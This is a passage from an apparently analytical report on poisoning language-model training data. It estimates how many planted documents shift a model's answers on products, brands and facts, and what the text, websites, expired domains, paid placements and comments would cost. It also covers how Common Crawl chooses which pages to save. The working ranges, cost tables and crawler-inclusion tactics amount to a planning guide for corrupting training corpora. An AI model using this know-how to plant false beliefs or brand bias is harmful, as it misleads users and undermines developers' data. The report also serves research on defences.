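The paper's text gives 8% as the result for one document, but its table lists it as the result for the untrained model. The model had read no documents about the 80 test facts, so the figures measure how well a general habit of accepting tagged facts carries over to new ones, not how many documents it takes to plant one. Training on more facts strengthened that habit much more than adding documents about each fact. On simpler questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. To implant a single fact for comparison, Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents.

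### Textbook facts that moved easily

Churina and colleagues gave 52 facts the same treatment in continued training and found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised or time-bound ones. If plausibility decided how much text is needed, the best-known facts should have been the hardest to change. One of the facts that shifted most was that ice hockey players hit a puck, which the models came to call a ball. When all the passages were false, preferences began to move after about 1,000 training steps of four passages each, or about 80 passages per fact.

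This contradicts the idea that familiarity protects a fact, but it is weaker evidence against the plausibility rule, because a common fact can still have a plausible rival. For example, "ball" is an easy mistake about a sport, however often people write "puck". All 52 facts were also fairly well known, so they allow little comparison between obscure and famous facts. Nobody outside the developer can count how often each fact appeared in pretraining, because the models' training corpus is not public.

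Models' answers about capital cities also changed quickly in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. With 500 false statements per country, half the number in the main experiment, two of the smaller models each gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 18 of 33 tests. In the smallest model's other 15 tests, the true capital was still more probable, but only by a factor of about 1.2 per token, down from about 100 million.

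A factor of 100 million is 18.4 in log-odds, so a few hundred statements had closed nearly all of a huge gap. The plausibility formula predicts this kind of result when nothing in the new text contradicts those statements. A pretraining corpus would also contain a vast number of pages about Paris that contradict them.

### Whether truth has an advantage

Pages about Paris might affect a model's answer more than pages about a false capital simply because they are true. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. The main measure was the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and to every error the problem-generating program could have made. A model that only copied the frequencies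 in its training data would score 50%.

When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model of 86 million parameters. Smaller models trained on the same text showed no preference for the truth. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the main experiments showed no preference for the truth at any size, including in a later series of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The exception was a narrower kind of false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem. In that case there was a slight preference for the truth, which Krestnikov cannot explain.

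The first version of the paper, from March 2026, attributed the preference to compression, because a model can store one correct rule more compactly than many unrelated errors. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the evidence for this. The experiments had compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer at a time, and a model that spreads its probability over many wrong answers will favour the correct one in such a test even if it has no real preference for truth. In the 86-million-parameter model, that kind of test gave 87% and the fuller measure gave 59%.

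For consistent errors, frequency mattered far more than truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of cases. When 80% did, that rose to 90%. This is the clearest support for proportional growth, with r close to 1 for a bare majority. The evidence comes from small models and artificial text, but a test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. Models trained on equal numbers of real paragraphs and copies with names consistently swapped (every "France" turned into "Japan") showed no preference for the real ones.

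Planted text usually repeats one story, so a campaign should not expect to need more text merely because its claim is false. Genuine errors tend to disagree with each other, so they compete less strongly with the correct answer. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a 36% share, compared with the 20% predicted by frequencies alone.

The reliability of a source may not add much weight either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite respected institutions, invented ones or none, which made little difference to what the model accepted. Developers can still give good sources more weight by repeating them in the training data, and a campaign has to outweigh all the copies.

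Indirect evidence helps protect a textbook fact, and these maths problems mostly lacked it. Recipes, weather reports and engineering manuals all depend on the boiling point of water, even when they don't state it. Such text may explain why Slocum and colleagues' model could still identify the false law of gravity as false. It also connects the proportional rule with the plausibility rule, since a claim is implausible to a model partly because so much other text is hard to reconcile with it. If M includes that text, it could be many times the number of pages that state the fact.

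No known study has varied planted text and competing evidence together at pretraining scale. Krestnikov varied the ratio of the two in small models trained on maths, and Churina and colleagues varied it in models that had already finished pretraining. A direct test would use a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens and plant the same range of amounts of text for subjects with ten, a thousand and a million natural documents. Any value of r for a commercial model is a guess until someone runs such a test.

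### What protects an established brand

Brand comparisons have no textbook answer, so the protection must come from what models have learned about the brand names. Chu and Hou (2026) measured its strength in *Incumbent Advantage* by giving three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

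A familiar brand name helped mostly when the products were otherwise equal. In head-to-head comparisons, an invented brand won about half the time if its rating was 0.075 of a star higher or its price was 7.3% lower. Across more than 14,000 trials, ratings, prices and reviews explained 82% of the variation in ranking, and brand explained 1%.

The prompt in this experiment contained all the product details, so the result doesn't directly measure how many training documents would produce the same effect. The experiment also leaves out the hardest step for a new brand, which is getting the model to recall it at all. When a user simply asks for a good moisturiser, without listing any products, a high rating can't help a brand that the model doesn't recall.

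Many old and famous brands fail at that step too. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times per model, with web search turned off. The models never recommended L.L.Bean or Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets, Craftsman for cordless drills, or Braun for coffee makers. How readily consumers think of a brand had little to do with how prominently the models recommended it. The best predictor was how often people searched for the brand on Google, followed by how much they discussed it online. Advertising spending added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for these. These are correlations across 82 brands, so something else may cause both the searches and the recommendations.

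The models did know the missing brands. Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists when the prompts described shoppers with particular needs, and in 81% when the prompts used the company's own marketing language. For L.L.Bean, the figures were 5% and 89%. Text about a brand evidently does little to get it recommended unless it connects the brand with what the user has asked for.

Parikh found a similar pattern in models that had finished only pretraining. Given the opening "A well-known web browser is", one base model continued with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples. Given "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20. Part of the market leader's advantage therefore seems to come from the kind of text that names it, even before preference training changes the choice again. Text published to change a recommendation competes mainly with other text that gives advice,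 and there is much less of that than text that mentions the market leader.

Even so, it is usually enough to fill the available places. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked three chatbot systems 250 questions about five industries, including some that named brands to compare. For 204 of the questions, at least one of the study's 50 brands appeared in 80% or more of the answers. The brands' shares hardly changed between February and September 2026, but both rounds requested the same model versions, so this is little evidence about the effect of retraining.

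### Data voids

Changing a model's answer takes the least text in a data void, a subject on which little reliable text exists. The term comes from work on search engines, where anyone who writes a page for a query with few good results can reach the top of the list. Researchers dispute how far data voids explain the errors of chatbots that search the web, but the calculation for training is simple. When M is close to zero, the proportional rule gives an amount close to zero, so the amount required depends on the minimum a model needs to learn any new association.

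When a model has no information about a subject, its only other answer may be "I don't know". Slocum and colleagues asked their model about events after its knowledge cutoff. It declined to answer about half the time before fine-tuning on the false documents and about 20% of the time afterward. A kettle launched last month is in much the same position, and a claim that it is reliable contradicts nothing else the model knows.

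Voids are hard to find by looking at answers. Żatuchin counted a question as a "vacuum" if none of the study's brands appeared in at least half of the answers, and 7.6% of the questions qualified. A provisional check suggests that in most of these, the systems were naming companies outside the study's list. Questions with no favourite at all therefore seem to be rare in established industries.

A claim about a famous subject can still face little competing evidence, because only evidence about that particular claim counts against it. Thousands of pages discuss L.L.Bean, but few say whether its jackets suit a teacher who leads field trips. The same was true of the brand pairs in the pretraining experiments. False claims can also benefit from this lack of evidence. In the bushfire experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, models reported arrests for arson even when the training passages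 gave the correct number of people, 24, and were wrong only about what the police had done. Pages that confirm the number would do little to correct the error about arrests.

Subjects with little written about them also gain coverage over time. If the kettle sells, buyers and magazines will review it, and the next crawl will collect their reviews. A thousand planted documents that made up most of one year's text about the kettle may be a minority the next year, so keeping the same answer in later models takes more planted text than getting it into the first.

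### Working ranges for N

The estimates below are for distinct 500-token documents in a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. They use the flat threshold as a minimum, with proportional growth above it.

| Case | Working range for N | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product launched last month | 1,000 to 10,000 | Smallest doses that worked in pretraining, up to the top of Slocum and colleagues' range |
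| Established brand, narrow question | 1,000 to 10,000 | Few pages address the question |
| Established brand, general reputation | 10,000 to 1 million | Two planted documents for each opposing page, if opinion starts out evenly divided |
| Textbook fact | 1 million to 10 million or more | One to three planted documents for each page that states the fact |

The ranges describe the base model, and instruction tuning may remove most of the effect whatever the dose.

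The estimates in the first two rows are the most reliable, because several kinds of experiment give similar amounts of text. For general reputation, the main uncertainty is M, which a campaign could estimate from a public corpus. For the textbook fact, the main uncertainties are the value of r and the indirect evidence, and both could push the figure well past 10 million. Ten million documents would be only 0.05% of the corpus, so the amount of text on the web would not prevent such a campaign, but the campaign would have to write and publish all of them.

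## What the text and the places to publish it cost

Human writers producing two articles an hour would need about 2,500 working years to write ten million planted documents. A cheap language model can write them for roughly $2,800. The price of an attempt, c in the cost formula, therefore depends mostly on where the text is published.

### What researchers paid for planted text

The best-known price comes from Alber and colleagues, who say in a passage Tangermann quotes that the 2,000 vaccine articles in their smallest test cost $5 to generate. That is a quarter of a cent per article, or $5 per million tokens. Their supplement gives another price, under $100 for 50,000 medical articles averaging 600 tokens, or less than a fifth of a cent each. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheap OpenAI model at the time, and generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours.

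TechSpot quotes a third price from the same paper, under $100 for the 40,000 articles that the researchers projected would be needed for Meta's LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

All three figures cover only the cost of writing the articles. The researchers put their articles directly into a copy of a training corpus, so they paid for no websites, and no articles were missed by crawlers or removed by filters. The $5 is the price of the text, though news coverage often reports it as the price of corrupting a model.

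### The same articles at 2026 prices

In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for gpt-6-luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-6 family. Batch jobs, which return replies more slowly, cost half as much. In July, *Models & Pricing*, the price list of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gave $0.14 and $0.28 for its V4 Flash model. If each article needs 300 tokens of instructions, a 500-token article from gpt-6-luna costs $0.00028 at the standard rate, so one cent buys about 36 articles.

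The alternative is to rent a graphics processor (GPU) and run an open-weight model, which anybody can download. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) estimates from published benchmarks that a model with 8 billion parameters can write about 3,000 tokens a second on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, and read about 15,000. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed one type of A100 at $2.19 an hour in November 2026. At that price, writing a million tokens costs about $0.20 and reading a million costs about $0.04.

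| Job | Price in the paper | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-luna, batch | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Self-run model on a rented A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 articles of 500 tokens | $5 | $0.56 | $0.28 | $0.36 | $0.23 |
| 40,000 articles of 500 tokens | Under $100 | $11.20 | $5.60 | $7.28 | $4.54 |
| 50,000 articles of 600 tokens | Under $100 | $16.50 | $8.25 | $10.50 | $6.69 |

Text now costs between a sixth and a twentieth of what Alber and colleagues reported. At these prices, the dispute over whether N is a fixed number or a fixed share of the corpus hardly affects the cost of writing the articles. In a 10-trillion-token corpus, Alber and colleagues' smallest dose would be 2,000 articles if the number is fixed and 200,000 if the share is fixed. Writing them with gpt-6-luna would cost 56 cents in the first case and $56 in the second.

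The bill could be several times higher. Many models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and sellers charge for it as output. If a model produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token article, the output charge would triple. DeepSeek's model has a setting that turns the reasoning off. A campaign might also have the model revise each article, which would roughly double the cost.

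A model that writes much better is also affordable. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 100 times as much as gpt-6-luna. An article from it costs about 2.8 cents, so 1,000 articles cost about $28.

Prices can also rise. Google announced that the output price of its Gemini 3.8 Flash model would rise from $3.75 to $7.50 per million tokens on 1 January 2027, when a promotional rate ends. The increase would add about $19 to the output charges for a campaign of 10,000 articles.

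### Why running a model saves so little

*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* found that self-hosting, at $0.23 per million tokens, was about 65 times cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $15 per million output tokens. Self-hosting at that price costs about half as much as gpt-6-luna, and only slightly less than gpt-6-luna with the batch discount.

Some published figures for self-run models look far lower because they count input and output together. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) measured a small model on an H100, a newer GPU, for about five minutes and calculated a price of $0.054 per million tokens at a rent of $6.88 an hour. The model was choosing which other model should handle each request, so it read about four tokens for every one it wrote. A model writing articles writes more tokens than it reads, and writing a token takes much longer than reading one. If the whole rent were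 assigned to output, the same measurements would give $0.27 per million output tokens, or $0.17 at Runpod's price of $4.39 an hour for the equivalent GPU.

The lowest rate for a large open-weight model also combines tokens read and written, and it assumes that the user is a large cloud company that owns the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* puts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at $0.011 per million tokens on a B200 GPU, in a test where the model read eight tokens for each one it wrote. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per dollar* puts such a company's cost at $1.73 per GPU-hour, while Runpod rented out the same GPU for $7.99. At Runpod's price, the rate rises to about $0.05 per million tokens. Charging all of that to output gives at most about $0.46 per million output tokens, compared with $0.50 for the hosted gpt-6-luna, or $0.25 in a batch.

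A campaign that already owns a suitable computer pays less. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports running costs of $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens on recent gaming cards, 40 to 230 times less than the price of the cheaper hosted models. These are essentially electricity costs, and the paper adds the price of the card separately when it calculates how long the card takes to pay for itself. At those rates, the electricity for a million 500-token articles would cost no more than a few dollars, although this again depends on the mix of input and output.

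A GPU costs much more per token when it is mostly idle. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports an apparent cost of $0.238 per million tokens for a self-run Llama model, but estimates about $7.60 for the Llama and Qwen models when the GPU was almost idle. Someone generating text to plant can avoid this extra cost by running the whole job at once and ending the rental when it finishes.

### Human writing, translation and copying

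A 500-token article is about 375 words. Suppose a writer earns $15 an hour and writes two articles an hour, which is fast for anything that requires research. Each article then costs $7.50, about 27,000 times as much as one from gpt-6-luna. If the writer were paid $1 per article instead, each would still cost over 3,500 times as much.

Paying someone the same wage to check each article for one minute costs 25 cents, nearly 900 times the price of generating the article. A campaign that checks every article before publishing it therefore spends almost all its money on checking. Without these checks, it may publish refusals, invented product details or praise for the wrong printer, and so spend some of its money on text that supports a competing answer.

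Translating an article is hardly cheaper than writing a new one. Google describes its Flash-Lite models as suited to translation, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, translating a 500-token article costs about $0.0009, or half that in a batch. With gpt-6-luna it costs about $0.0003, practically the same as a new article, because the model still has to write 500 tokens, in addition to reading the original 500. Translation costs more for languages that need more tokens for the same content.

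Translating existing articles avoids the work of deciding what new ones should say. A manufacturer with 2,000 help pages, or a government with a news agency, already has years of material that suits its purpose. Translating the help pages into ten languages with gpt-6-luna would cost about $6. But most of the translations would be in languages other than the one a particular user asks in, and the estimates of N come from English-language experiments, which don't show how well a claim planted in Polish carries over to answers in English.

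Republishing an article unchanged involves no writing cost, but the reprints are worthless because developers remove exact copies from training data. Translating or rewriting the article avoids this for a fraction of a cent per copy, so plain copying saves too little to matter.

### A new website

The cheapest place to publish a long article is usually a site that the campaign controls. The site needs a domain (its address, rented by the year from a registrar) and hosting (space on a computer that serves the pages). Prices depend on the ending of the address, introductory discounts and the level of service. Assuming about $12 a year for the domain and $5 a month for hosting, the site costs about $72 a year. Some hosts charge nothing for small, simple sites, and many blogging platforms also include a free address.

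This price depends mainly on the number of separate sites, and the volume of text has little effect on it. A million articles of 500 tokens each take up a little over 2 gigabytes. Runpod, which sells storage but is not a web host, charges $0.07 per gigabyte a month, so storing them all would cost about 15 cents a month.

| Documents on each site | Sites needed for 1,000 documents | Yearly cost | Cost per published document |
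|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | $72 | $0.07 |
| 100 | 10 | $720 | $0.72 |
| 10 | 100 | $7,200 | $7.20 |
| 1 | 1,000 | $72,000 | $72 |

The table includes separate hosting for each site. Sharing one hosting account between sites would bring the cost closer to the price of the domains alone, which is $1,200 for 100. Somebody also has to set up each site, and one hour of work at $15 costs more than a year's domain registration.

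The option in the first row is cheap but risky. A single blocklist entry would remove every document, and a crawler that visits only a few pages of an unknown site may miss most of the documents.

A campaign that only wants its text in training data can stop paying rent once a crawler has saved the pages. OpenAI's web collection for GPT-6 Astra goes back to 2013, so text from pages rented for one year may end up in several later models. A campaign that also wants chatbots to find its pages through live search has to keep paying.

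### What $60 of expired domains could control

When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can register it and decide what appears at its old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out how much training data someone could control this way. They studied image datasets used to train vision models and image generators. One of these, LAION-400M, lists about 408 million image addresses with captions but does not include the images, so each developer has to download them from their original domains. If one of those domains has a new owner, the developer gets whatever image that owner provides, paired with the old caption.

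The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in the lists, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if at least one registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains held by speculators, which are often slow and expensive to buy, so their price covers only expired domains that nobody else had bought.

At July 2023 prices from Google Domains, a registrar that has since closed, a buyer could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, at 0.15 cents each. With $1,000, a buyer could control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in the ten datasets, according to the paper's text, or between 0.01% and 0.61% according to a revised table that covers thirteen datasets. The price per image rises with the budget, because a buyer starts with the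 domains that hold the most images per dollar. In LAION-400M, $1,000 bought control of about five times as many images as $60 did.

Older lists were easier to take over because more of their domains had expired. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in the English part of a much larger 2022 dataset. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, 30 August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some of the earliest had already expired.

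Carlini and colleagues also tested whether so few images could affect a model. In a copy of LAION-400M, they replaced images that a buyer could have controlled for up to $1,000, then trained a model on that copy to match pictures with descriptions. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for each of ten targets. The model mislabeled the chosen picture for 60% of the targets. In a similar test, a safety filter flagged a harmless picture as unsuitable for 90% of the targets. The researchers made these changes on their own machines, so no other developer received a planted image.

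To find out whether anyone still downloaded the lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. Their servers received about 15 million requests a month, and 77% of the traffic appeared to come from the most popular program for downloading such lists. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset and at least half of its requests were for those images. By this strict test, more than 800 downloads over six months could have picked up planted images, but the servers returned an error message instead.

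They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they looked for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures. Only one domain had done so, and its new owner was a speculator who replaced every image with an advertisement. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. The search covered two datasets and would have missed an attacker who changed only a few pictures on a small site. It is therefore decent evidence against large-scale abuse before 2023, but not much evidence about later years.

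### Why the $60 figure does not apply to text

The low price depends on developers sharing these datasets as lists of addresses. The buyer's addresses were already on the list, so a developer who downloaded the dataset later would request the buyer's images without the buyer doing anything more. The inclusion rate in the cost formula was therefore close to 100% for every later download, apart from failures and filtering.

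A text corpus such as Common Crawl stores the pages themselves. If a gardening blog was in the 2019 crawl and its domain expired in 2024, a new owner can't change the 2019 copy. Buying the domain affects only later crawls, and the new pages have to get through collection and filtering like any others. Other sites may still link to the domain, which can make a crawler visit sooner or more often, but this raises the inclusion rate by an unknown amount and doesn't guarantee inclusion.

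Useful old links also raise a domain's price. Speculators and search marketers look for expired domains with a good history, and the better ones can sell at auction for far more than the normal registration fee. The domains in the study were cheap partly because the researchers had excluded most of the ones these buyers want. Someone planting text would often want those same domains, so $60 is a poor guide to what they would pay.

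### Integrity checks and search rules

The main defence against changed images is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. The publisher includes a hash of each original image in the list, and a developer's download program discards any image whose hash differs. Maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers also wrote an optional hash check for the most popular download program.

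The check protects a dataset well but makes it much smaller. Of the 3.3 million images in the dataset mentioned above, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A developer who requires a match therefore loses over 60% of the images still available. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

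Reviewers for a 2024 security conference objected that the paper's attack works only where developers have left out standard protection, so it exposes no deep flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked that protection. Both points seem right. The weakness has a simple technical fix, but the fix loses data, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

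Hashes can't do the same for a web crawl. They can show that a stored copy hasn't changed since the crawl, but when a crawler first downloads a planted page, there is no trusted original to compare it with. A page can also change completely for legitimate reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest giving more trust to claims that appear on many different sites. This would raise the number of sites a campaign needs, but it would also penalise true information that only one site has published.

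In March 2024, Google added "expired domain abuse" to its spam policies. The rule covers buying an expired domain and filling it with material of little value to readers, mainly to exploit the old site's search ranking. Google can rank such a site lower or remove it from its results. The same update extended Google's rules on mass-produced pages and on third-party material published on an established site to exploit its reputation.

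These rules lower the value of an expired domain to search marketers, but they do not apply to Common Crawl or an AI company's crawler. A site that vanishes from Google may still enter a training corpus. The rules probably affect training indirectly, because a site that nobody can find attracts fewer new links, and people running a campaign can no longer count on income from search visitors while they wait for the crawler.

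### Paid articles, press releases and comments

Established websites also sell space for sponsored articles, which a customer pays the site to publish, sometimes with a label. Prices range from tens of dollars on a small blog to thousands on a well-known news site, and many sellers negotiate each price privately. The $200 used earlier is a reasonable round figure for a modest site. At that price, the space costs about 700,000 times as much as text from gpt-6-luna.

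A press release can cost far more per distinct document than per page. Suppose a distribution service charges $300 and 100 news sites carry the release automatically. That is $3 per page, but the 100 pages contain the same text, and a developer who removes duplicates may keep only one. The price per distinct document would then be $300, and 100 different releases would cost $30,000.

Comments are cheap because many blogs and forums let visitors post for free, so an attempt costs only the short text and the computing and labour needed to submit it. A 50-token comment from gpt-6-luna costs about $0.00006, including 300 tokens of instructions. If each page tried costs a tenth of a cent, as assumed earlier, and Graf and colleagues' inclusion rate of 0.13% applies, an included comment costs about 77 cents.

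The price of a comment isn't directly comparable with the price of an article, because comments are shorter. Ten comments of 50 tokens contain as much text as one 500-token document, and together they cost $7.70. A page on a site with 1,000 documents costs 7 cents to publish, so it would be the cheaper source of planted tokens unless fewer than about 1% of such pages reached the corpus. Comments have the advantage that they are spread over other people's sites, so no single blocklist entry removes them all. Their low price also excludes the burden on site owners, who have to pay for moderation and delete the spam.

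### The largest item on the bill

The next table gives the cost of publishing the number of documents estimated earlier for each case, from a new product (the fewest) to a textbook fact (the most). It assumes that every published document enters the corpus. If only 10% did, every figure would be ten times higher, provided that each document had different text.

| Item | 1,000 documents | 10,000 documents | 1 million documents | 10 million documents |
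|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from gpt-6-luna | $0.28 | $2.80 | $280 | $2,800 |
| Text from GPT-6 Astra | $28 | $280 | $28,000 | $280,000 |
| Text from human writers, at $7.50 each | $7,500 | $75,000 | $7.5 million | $75 million |
| New websites with 1,000 documents each | $72 | $720 | $72,000 | $720,000 |
| Sponsored articles, at $200 each | $200,000 | $2 million | $200 million | $2 billion |

With a cheap model, places to publish cost far more than the text, about 250 times as much even on the campaign's own websites. The text would cost more only if a single $72 site carried more than about 257,000 articles. The threshold is about 2,600 articles per site with GPT-6 Astra and about ten with human writers.

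The placement prices are rough assumptions, but even if websites cost a tenth as much as assumed here, they would still cost 25 times as much as text from gpt-6-luna. Labour is the main expense when hosting is free, and also in the smallest campaigns. A week of a programmer's time at $50 an hour costs $2,000, far more than the $72.28 for a thousand machine-written articles and a site to put them on.

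Cheaper language models will therefore do little to reduce the total further. If generating text were free, a campaign that publishes 10,000 documents on its own websites would save $2.80 out of about $723. If the inclusion rate fell from 10% to 1%, the cost of getting 10,000 documents included would rise from about $7,200 to $72,000.

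## Which pages crawlers collect, and when

The inclusion rate can't be higher than the share of planted pages that a crawler saves, because later steps can't restore a page the crawler didn't save. Common Crawl is the best place to study this first loss because it publishes its archives, its ranking data and much of its reasoning, and because many developers use it. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

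A single crawl can miss most known domains. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawler saved 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains in two weeks, or about 65 pages per domain. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive. Common Crawl's map of the links between domains for June to August 2026 contains 119.7 million domains, more than three times as many as the August crawl saved pages from. Nobody can say what share of the web the crawl covered, because servers generate many pages only on request.

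### How an address gets onto the list

Common Crawl's crawler works from a private list of addresses. New addresses come from links on the pages saved in the previous crawl, from a small extra crawl just before each main one, and from sitemaps, which are files where site owners list their own pages. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, described these sources on a public mailing list in a reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*.

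Sitemaps cover fewer sites than links do. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (Behrendt, 2022), another discussion on the same list, Nagel said that sitemaps supplied addresses from about 12 million domains, while the crawler visited more than 30 million. A colleague added that the crawler takes only a sample of each sitemap, and only from sites rated as important. For its July 2017 crawl, Common Crawl added 300 million new addresses within four links of 50 million popular home pages, plus 250 million picked at random from sitemaps.

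Before each crawl, a program scores every address on the list to choose which ones to visit. The score starts from the page's ranking and rises with the time since the last visit. It falls if the crawler hasn't found a link to the page recently, or if the last visit found an error or an unchanged page. The program drops the lowest-scoring addresses, sorts the rest and selects addresses up to a limit for each domain. As a result, a few top pages appear in almost every crawl, while others appear once in several years. If the crawler finds no sign of an address for 13 months, it removes the address from the list, but the archive keeps any copy it already has.

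Crawlers never visit some domains. In *New to Common Crawl* (Player One, 2018), Nagel gave a user the usual reasons: the owner forbids crawling, the server doesn't respond, the crawler hasn't found the domain, its rank is too low, or it is one of about 350,000 domains that Common Crawl had listed as spam. Each crawl then reached about 30 million domains, but a year of crawls together reached 55 million, so many low-ranking domains were included in some months but not others.

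### Harmonic centrality

The limit for each domain depends on its harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from the rest of the web. As Nagel put it in an answer to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, a domain's rank on this measure defines how many of its addresses the crawler samples. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define the harmonic centrality of a domain x as

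H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

The sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links you must follow to get from y to x. A domain that links directly to x adds 1, a domain two links away adds one half, and a domain with no route to x adds nothing.

Suppose the web has only six domains. A newspaper and an encyclopedia link to each other. A university links to the newspaper, the newspaper links to a cookery blog, and the blog links to a kettle maker's new site. A forum links to none of the others.

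| Domain | Links to reach the kettle site | Adds to its score |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery blog | 1 | 1 |
| Newspaper | 2 | 0.5 |
| Encyclopedia | 3 | 0.33 |
| University | 3 | 0.33 |
| Forum | No route | 0 |
| Total | | 2.17 |

If the newspaper also linked directly to the kettle site, the score would rise to 3, because the newspaper would contribute 1 and the encyclopedia and the university 0.5 each. A link from a new, empty domain would raise the score slightly more, by a whole point.

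That last result reverses on the real web. Suppose that 100 million domains can reach the kettle site in four links, and that one link from a central site shortens all those routes to three. Each domain then adds 1/3 to the score instead of 1/4, which raises it by about 8.3 million. Getting the same rise from new domains would take about 8.3 million of them, which would cost $100 million a year at $12 each. The crawler would also have to visit them all to see their links. A single link would rarely shorten every route, but even if it shortened only a tenth of them, matching its effect with new domains would cost $10 million a year.

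This is why Common Crawl considers the measure harder to manipulate than PageRank, the older formula invented by Google's founders, in which groups of spam sites can inflate their scores by linking to one another. Common Crawl's explanatory page measures distances outward from the domain, but it refers readers to Boldi and Vigna, who count incoming routes. Counting incoming routes makes more sense, since otherwise a site could raise its score simply by linking to popular sites. Burns (2026) likewise writes in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* that one incoming link from the web's core can do more for a site than dozens from isolated sites.

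Burns, who works for Common Crawl, also suggests that sites with higher scores get more visits, appear in more crawls and so have more weight in training data. The extra visits and appearances follow from how the crawler works, but the extra weight depends on how the developer handles duplicates. If the developer removes exact copies across ten crawls, a page saved unchanged in all ten counts only once.

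Ranks may also be unstable, because the map of links used to calculate them changes a lot. According to Common Crawl, the map for April to June 2025 had 2.2 billion links between domains. The number reached 6.6 billion in the autumn and fell to 2.5 billion by the summer of 2026. It is unclear how far this moved the ranks of ordinary sites.

### Why extra pages stop helping

If a site has P pages and the crawler takes at most L of them, one crawl saves P or L pages, whichever is smaller. Once P exceeds L, adding pages mostly just lowers each page's chance of being saved. The table uses the August average of 65 pages for L and the earlier estimate of $72 a year for the cost of a website.

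| Pages on the site | Pages saved in one crawl | Share saved | Site cost per saved page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% | $1.44 |
| 100 | 65 | 65% | $1.11 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% | $1.11 |
| 10,000 | 65 | 0.65% | $1.11 |

A thousand documents on one site seemed to cost 7 cents each to publish. If the crawler saves only 65 of them, each saved document costs about 15 times as much.

Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler learns which pages rarely change and visits them less and less often, which leaves room for pages it has not seen. Over several crawls, the archive therefore collects more of a site than the page count of any one crawl suggests.

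The December 2019 crawl saved roughly 7–11% of jpl.nasa.gov, the site of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It held 128,406 addresses from the site, while Google estimated that the site had 1.2 million files and Bing estimated 1.8 million. It held seven PDF files, while each search engine estimated more than 50,000. In *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?* (Allison, 2020), a user asked why the crawl seemed to hold only 14,505 files from the site, a count that was too low because the user's query had returned only part of the results. Nagel replied that the crawler has to sample and to limit the pages it takes from each domain. All the 2019 crawls together held about 340,000 distinct addresses from the laboratory's ten largest subdomains, which is around 2.7 times as many as the December crawl held but still leaves out most of the site.

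If the same ratio applied to the kettle site, a year of crawls would save about 170 pages, at 42 cents each. Getting 10,000 documents into the archive would then take about 58 sites and cost around $4,200 a year, compared with $720 for ten sites if the crawler saved everything. The laboratory's ratio may not apply to a small site, and 65 pages is probably too high for a new one, because a few very large domains raise the average. Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl included 19.4 million pages from blogspot.com alone.

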